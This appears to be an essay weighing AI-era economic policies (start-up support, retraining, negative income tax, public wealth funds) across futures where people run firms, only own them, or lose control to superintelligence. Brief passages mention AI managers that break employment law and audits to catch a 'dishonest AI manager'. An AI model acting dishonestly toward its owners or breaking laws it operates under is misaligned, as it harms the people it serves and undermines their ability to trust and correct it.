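In April 2026 OpenAI published a short paper of policy ideas for the approach of superintelligence. Its summary of the paper, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes a proposal called "AI-first entrepreneurs", which would help workers start AI-powered businesses by lowering their overheads and giving them shared tools, finance and infrastructure. For example, a baker who doesn't know bookkeeping could then open her own shop. Another proposal, a "Right to AI", would make AI and training in its use affordable for everyone.

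Both proposals assume that people will go on founding and running firms. Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* quotes the paper's definition of superintelligence as AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". By that definition, a baker with an AI assistant would run her shop worse than an AI would without her, so the proposal makes sense mainly for the years before superintelligence. This is a fair reading, since OpenAI writes that a transition is only beginning. But the help would then stop being useful at a date nobody knows, which makes it hard to plan around. For example, a ten-year loan would be a bad idea if the shop could compete for only five years.

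Most critics had other objections. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, pointed out that OpenAI's section on entrepreneurs gives state and federal government no role, and called it "a product pitch, not a policy". The new founders would presumably buy their AI from a company like OpenAI. He added that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill whose audits, incident reports and public computing for start-ups resemble ideas in its paper. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also expressed concern about the company's self-interest, but described the paper as more visionary than anything public institutions had produced.

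OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the goal was "really to start a conversation", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. OpenAI's official announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and mentions more than 400 responses. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the ideas are vague, but it doesn't explain why the company opposed similar ideas in California.

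OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), which followed in September, is more specific. It recommends that governments offer founders computing credits, technical help, places to test products and simpler company registration. It also states its assumption about people plainly: "People still set the goals, supply the context, judge results, and take responsibility." As evidence that AI already helps founders, OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT has assisted at least 4 million Americans who run, are starting or plan to start a business. That estimate might include people without serious plans. Even an exact count would cover only the tools of 2026, which people can clearly use to run businesses, so it wouldn't show whether they would still run them after superintelligence.

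OpenAI also proposes testing whether introducing AI expands what people can "initiate, decide, create, or own", or mainly helps an institution monitor and control them. Andon Market would probably fail this test, because its clerks work with a very capable AI all day but take their instructions from it.

OpenAI's own data suggest that access to AI won't be enough to keep small firms competitive. In June 2026, the 10% of its business customers that used AI most generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes much of the gap to training, better tools and reorganised work. A programme that gave every baker the same model might therefore still leave small bakeries further behind each month, even while people ran all the firms.

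### Helping people who lose their jobs

Economists who study public budgets usually begin their analysis with employees. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four ways AI might change the United States over 30 years. In the mildest, everyone's income rises in proportion. In the harshest, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Even then, the economy is only about 35 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, and most people still have jobs. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, work's share of income eventually disappears.

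Dynan and colleagues consider wage insurance, among other policies, for people who lose their jobs. An American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years. Suppose an AI replaces the manager of the bakery chain, who earned 60,000 pounds, and she becomes a baker on 30,000. A similar scheme would pay her 15,000 pounds a year. Because she would get the money only after finding work, it would encourage her to take a new job. They cite research in which the American scheme substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. But she would get nothing if there were no new job for her.

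The evidence on training is mixed. Dynan and colleagues report large, lasting gains from programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for industries with strong local demand. Training and other support under the trade programme also raised annual earnings, but the gain faded over the following decade, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

Whether retraining pays off therefore depends heavily on how long people keep their jobs afterwards. If a course costs 10,000 pounds and raises a worker's pay by 3,000 pounds a year, the net gain is 5,000 pounds after five years, but there is a net loss of 4,000 pounds if AI takes the job after two. Dynan and colleagues favour courses short enough for people to retrain again later. This is good advice if nobody knows how long the transition will last.

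They also discuss abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing someone, or of being self-employed, by roughly 15 per cent. That could save many jobs in which people and AI cost about the same. It would hardly help the human manager in the earlier bakery example, who left the owner 100,000 pounds a year worse off than an AI would. Cutting the cost of her 60,000-pound salary by 15 per cent would reduce that difference to 91,000 pounds.

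### Sharing the profits when people only own

For their harshest scenario, Dynan and colleagues add a universal basic income, higher taxes on capital and some public ownership of businesses. The American tax system would otherwise miss much of the gain, because it taxes capital more lightly than wages. They estimate that the government would collect about $15 of every extra $100 that went to capital owners in the richest fifth, compared with nearly $26 if those people earned the extra income from both work and capital.

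That difference has a large effect on the federal budget. After 30 years, AI would reduce federal debt by 49 per cent of GDP, the same as in a scenario with half as much extra productivity growth. If the income came from both work and capital, the reduction would be 94 per cent of GDP. The 15-dollar figure is rough because it depends on guesses about tax evasion and the share of income from new investments. But the same problem would arise whenever an owner replaced a well-paid manager with an AI and kept the manager's salary as profit.

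A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends a negative income tax as the basis of a "least regret" strategy. Under such a tax, the government pays people with low earnings instead of taxing them. With a guarantee of 12,000 pounds and a withdrawal rate of one half, for example:

*payment* = 12,000 − 0.5 × *earnings*

Someone with no earnings gets 12,000 pounds, someone who earns 10,000 gets 7,000, and someone who earns 24,000 or more gets nothing. The payments rise automatically as wages fall, and people don't have to prove that AI took their jobs. Dynan and colleagues think proving this could be especially hard, because AI affects so much of the economy at once.

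The researchers used an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. The method can compare many combinations quickly, but it cannot replace trying a policy on real people. If nobody earned wages, the owners of capital would also have to fund any negative income tax. With an average income of £40,000, paying everyone £12,000 would take 30 per cent of all income.

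Another possibility is to make everyone an owner. OpenAI proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give each citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider economy. In a paper quoted by The Decoder, it warns that the gains might otherwise go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI". If average income is 40,000 pounds, half of it comes from capital, and a public fund owns a tenth of all capital and pays out everything it earns, each person receives 2,000 pounds a year. If average income then triples and all of it comes from capital because people can no longer earn wages, each person receives 12,000 pounds.

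A reader of OpenAI's newsletter posted a bot's argument that such a fund was circular because it needed taxes from the workers AI would displace. That is wrong if the government acquires shares directly or taxes capital. The bot's better argument was that a country that taxes AI investment heavily may lose it to one that doesn't.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives priority to expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10 per cent, with extra support for particular industries. It suggests basic income, public funds and sharing company equity only if unemployment becomes unprecedented, and the company says it is less certain about the right answers in that case. Waiting is sensible for benefits, which a government can raise quickly, but riskier for shares, because by the time AI has displaced most workers, they may cost far more than the government can pay.

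Dividends wouldn't replace everything people get from work. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67 per cent thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39 per cent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent a universal payment. These attitudes may depend partly on social expectations. In Germany, long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when their official status changed to retired.

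Broad ownership could also keep people running more businesses than help for start-ups would. In an earlier example, the owner of a bakery chain lost 40,000 pounds a year in profit by managing it herself. Four people who could each spare 10,000 pounds a year in dividends could afford to run such a chain together because they enjoyed it, even if an AI would manage it better.

### When people might lose control

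All these payments depend on people keeping enough control to tax companies and collect dividends. Dynan and colleagues explicitly leave the regulation of AI out of their analysis. That is reasonable for a paper about the federal budget, but it means a government can't use the paper to decide how to divide its attention between sharing the gains from AI and preventing a disaster.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), another essay from Google DeepMind's economists, evaluates eleven policies on welfare, feasibility, whether they would work in different scenarios, and whether they would give people more agency and democratic power. The last criterion matters a great deal if governments may stop needing their citizens. People who fear a loss of control, however, doubt the summary's claim that society has "the capacity and tools to shape our economic trajectory".

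*Welcome to the Machine*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes OpenAI's warning about "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems". Nine of OpenAI's twenty ideas concern risks and accountability, including audits, incident reports and plans for containing dangerous AI, but none of the twenty is to stop developing superintelligence. The institute, which favours free markets, objects to schemes to control AI, describing them as "progressive tools to control society".

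Byrnes expects either a permanent ban or a catastrophe, so on his view the question of whether to build superintelligence should come first. Dividends would still be worth planning for despite the risk of catastrophe. If there is a 20 per cent chance that people lose everything, a fund that would otherwise pay 12,000 pounds a year still pays 9,600 on average. But people would lose far more than their dividends in a catastrophe, so reducing the chance from 20 to 19 per cent could easily be worth more than any improvement in how the fund shares its money.

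The two aims can also conflict. Salvaggio complains that OpenAI's fund would in effect enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund". If people's incomes rose with the profits of AI companies, a government that wanted to halt AI development would have to ask voters to accept smaller dividends. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would weaken this effect, but not by much if AI ran most of the economy.

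Anthropic also suggests encouraging firms to displace workers gradually. This would give workers time to find other jobs, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the development of more dangerous systems, since a laboratory can build one while every other business still has a human manager.

### Whether to build skills or wealth

Individuals face a similar choice. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told AI researchers that someone who expects AI to replace all their work within a few years should perhaps make money as fast as possible. Many people in Silicon Valley have chosen to do this, and some joke about a "permanent underclass" of those who don't get rich in time. Narayanan expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he advises building skills that complement it, along with taste, judgment and initiative. If he is right, people who chase money now may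 miss the best time in history to learn.

The opposite mistake could be just as harmful. Someone who spends ten years developing her judgment may have no savings when an AI with better judgment replaces her, and she may never get another chance to earn any. If she saves instead and AI turns out to be only a tool, she will have lost some valuable years but can still learn later.

Most people can both build skills and save, because skills help them earn the money they save. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise steeply until machines take over the last task, so a skilled worker's best-paid years may come just before her pay collapses. A young baker could learn to run a shop with AI agents and put part of her income into a wide range of shares, which seems better than relying entirely on one forecast.

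However, few people can save enough to live on, so for most people saving can't replace public policy. If the baker invests 300 pounds a month and earns 5 per cent a year, she will have about 46,600 pounds after ten years, which would earn her about 2,300 pounds a year at the same rate. Her shares might rise enormously if AI makes companies more profitable, but her rent might too.

### What charities should plan for

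Charities sometimes assume that people will still run campaigns after artificial superintelligence, just as entrepreneurs assume that people will still run businesses. Some animal advocates expect advanced AI to invent cheap meat grown from cells, but expect farming lobbies to keep getting it banned. They conclude that the movement will still need skilled campaigners, policy experts and good relations with politicians. One funder has invited proposals for training charity staff to use AI, and for AI systems that find grants and write applications.

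A critic within the animal movement replies that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, perhaps because people choose to stop it, or superintelligence changes the world so much that today's laws and lobbies no longer matter. If AI can do anything a person can, it can campaign and give policy advice better than the charity's staff. The critic thinks the advocates treat AI as a way to speed up research and forget that it could do their own jobs. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about people who imagine powerful AI and still expect to be the entrepreneurs.

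The critic is right that such plans are inconsistent if they assume full AGI, but the claim that nothing lies in between is too strong. AI could greatly speed up research on cultivated meat years before it could win an election or overrule a regulator, and a charity would then need people who understood both. Even the critic thinks training staff to use AI is useful for a limited time.

Another advocate doubted that the argument should redirect much charity spending, because a future that strange gives researchers little to base recommendations on. The critic agreed that conventional campaigning is worthwhile in case AGI doesn't arrive soon or proves too unpredictable to plan for. For people who want to influence the arrival of AGI, the critic suggested research on how AI might treat animals and, less confidently, campaigning for a pause in AI development. A charity could do both kinds of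 work, but it should know which future each project is meant for.

### Planning for the transition

Planning for the transition makes sense even for people who expect superintelligence to end human management, because workers who lose their jobs in the meantime will need an income. The transition could last decades if Narayanan is right about how slowly organisations change.

It is also the period when people's decisions are most likely to matter. Governments still need workers and taxpayers, and people still run the companies that build AI. If Laine is right that whoever owns capital at the start will keep their advantage, sharing capital out early could do more than any later reform.

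Dynan and colleagues especially value policies that work in several scenarios, and Jacobs and Imas make this one of their criteria. The table applies the same idea to the question of who runs businesses.

| Policy | If people keep running firms | If people only own firms | If people might lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing credits and start-up support | Help more people found firms | Little use once AI founds better ones | Little protection |
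| Short training courses | Raise pay where demand is strong | Useful until the jobs disappear | Little protection |
| Negative income tax | Helps people through bad years | Supports people who own little | Works only while governments can collect taxes |
| Higher taxes on capital | Raise revenue but may discourage investment | Probably the main source of revenue | Work only while governments can enforce them |
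| Public wealth fund | Pays a small dividend | Pays a large dividend | May make voters reluctant to slow AI |
| Audits and incident reports | Show founders which tools are unreliable | Help owners catch a dishonest AI manager | May give early warning |
| Halting superintelligence | Loses better tools | Loses very large profits | Prevents the danger while the halt lasts |

A negative income tax has the advantage of depending on what people earn and not on a forecast. OpenAI's proposal for benefits that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold has a similar advantage, provided governments choose a measure that responds in time. The number of company directors, for instance, could be a poor measure because it might not change if the law kept requiring human directors.

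Taxing capital more like wages would also be useful in several futures, though a country might struggle to do it alone. A public fund that buys shares gradually would cost less than one started after AI had made its owners rich, and its shares would still be valuable if AI turned out to be only a useful tool. Audits and incident reports are worthwhile even for the AI managers of 2026, which forget their own orders and break employment law.

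OpenAI's proposal that firms should be able to move their data and AI agents from one supplier to another has received less attention, but it directly affects who controls a business. If the bakery's founder can take her records and recipes to a different AI, she can replace an AI manager she distrusts without closing her shops. If she can't, the supplier may have more power over the chain than she does, even if the AI obeys her every instruction. The right to switch would help her much less if every supplier sold copies of the same model.
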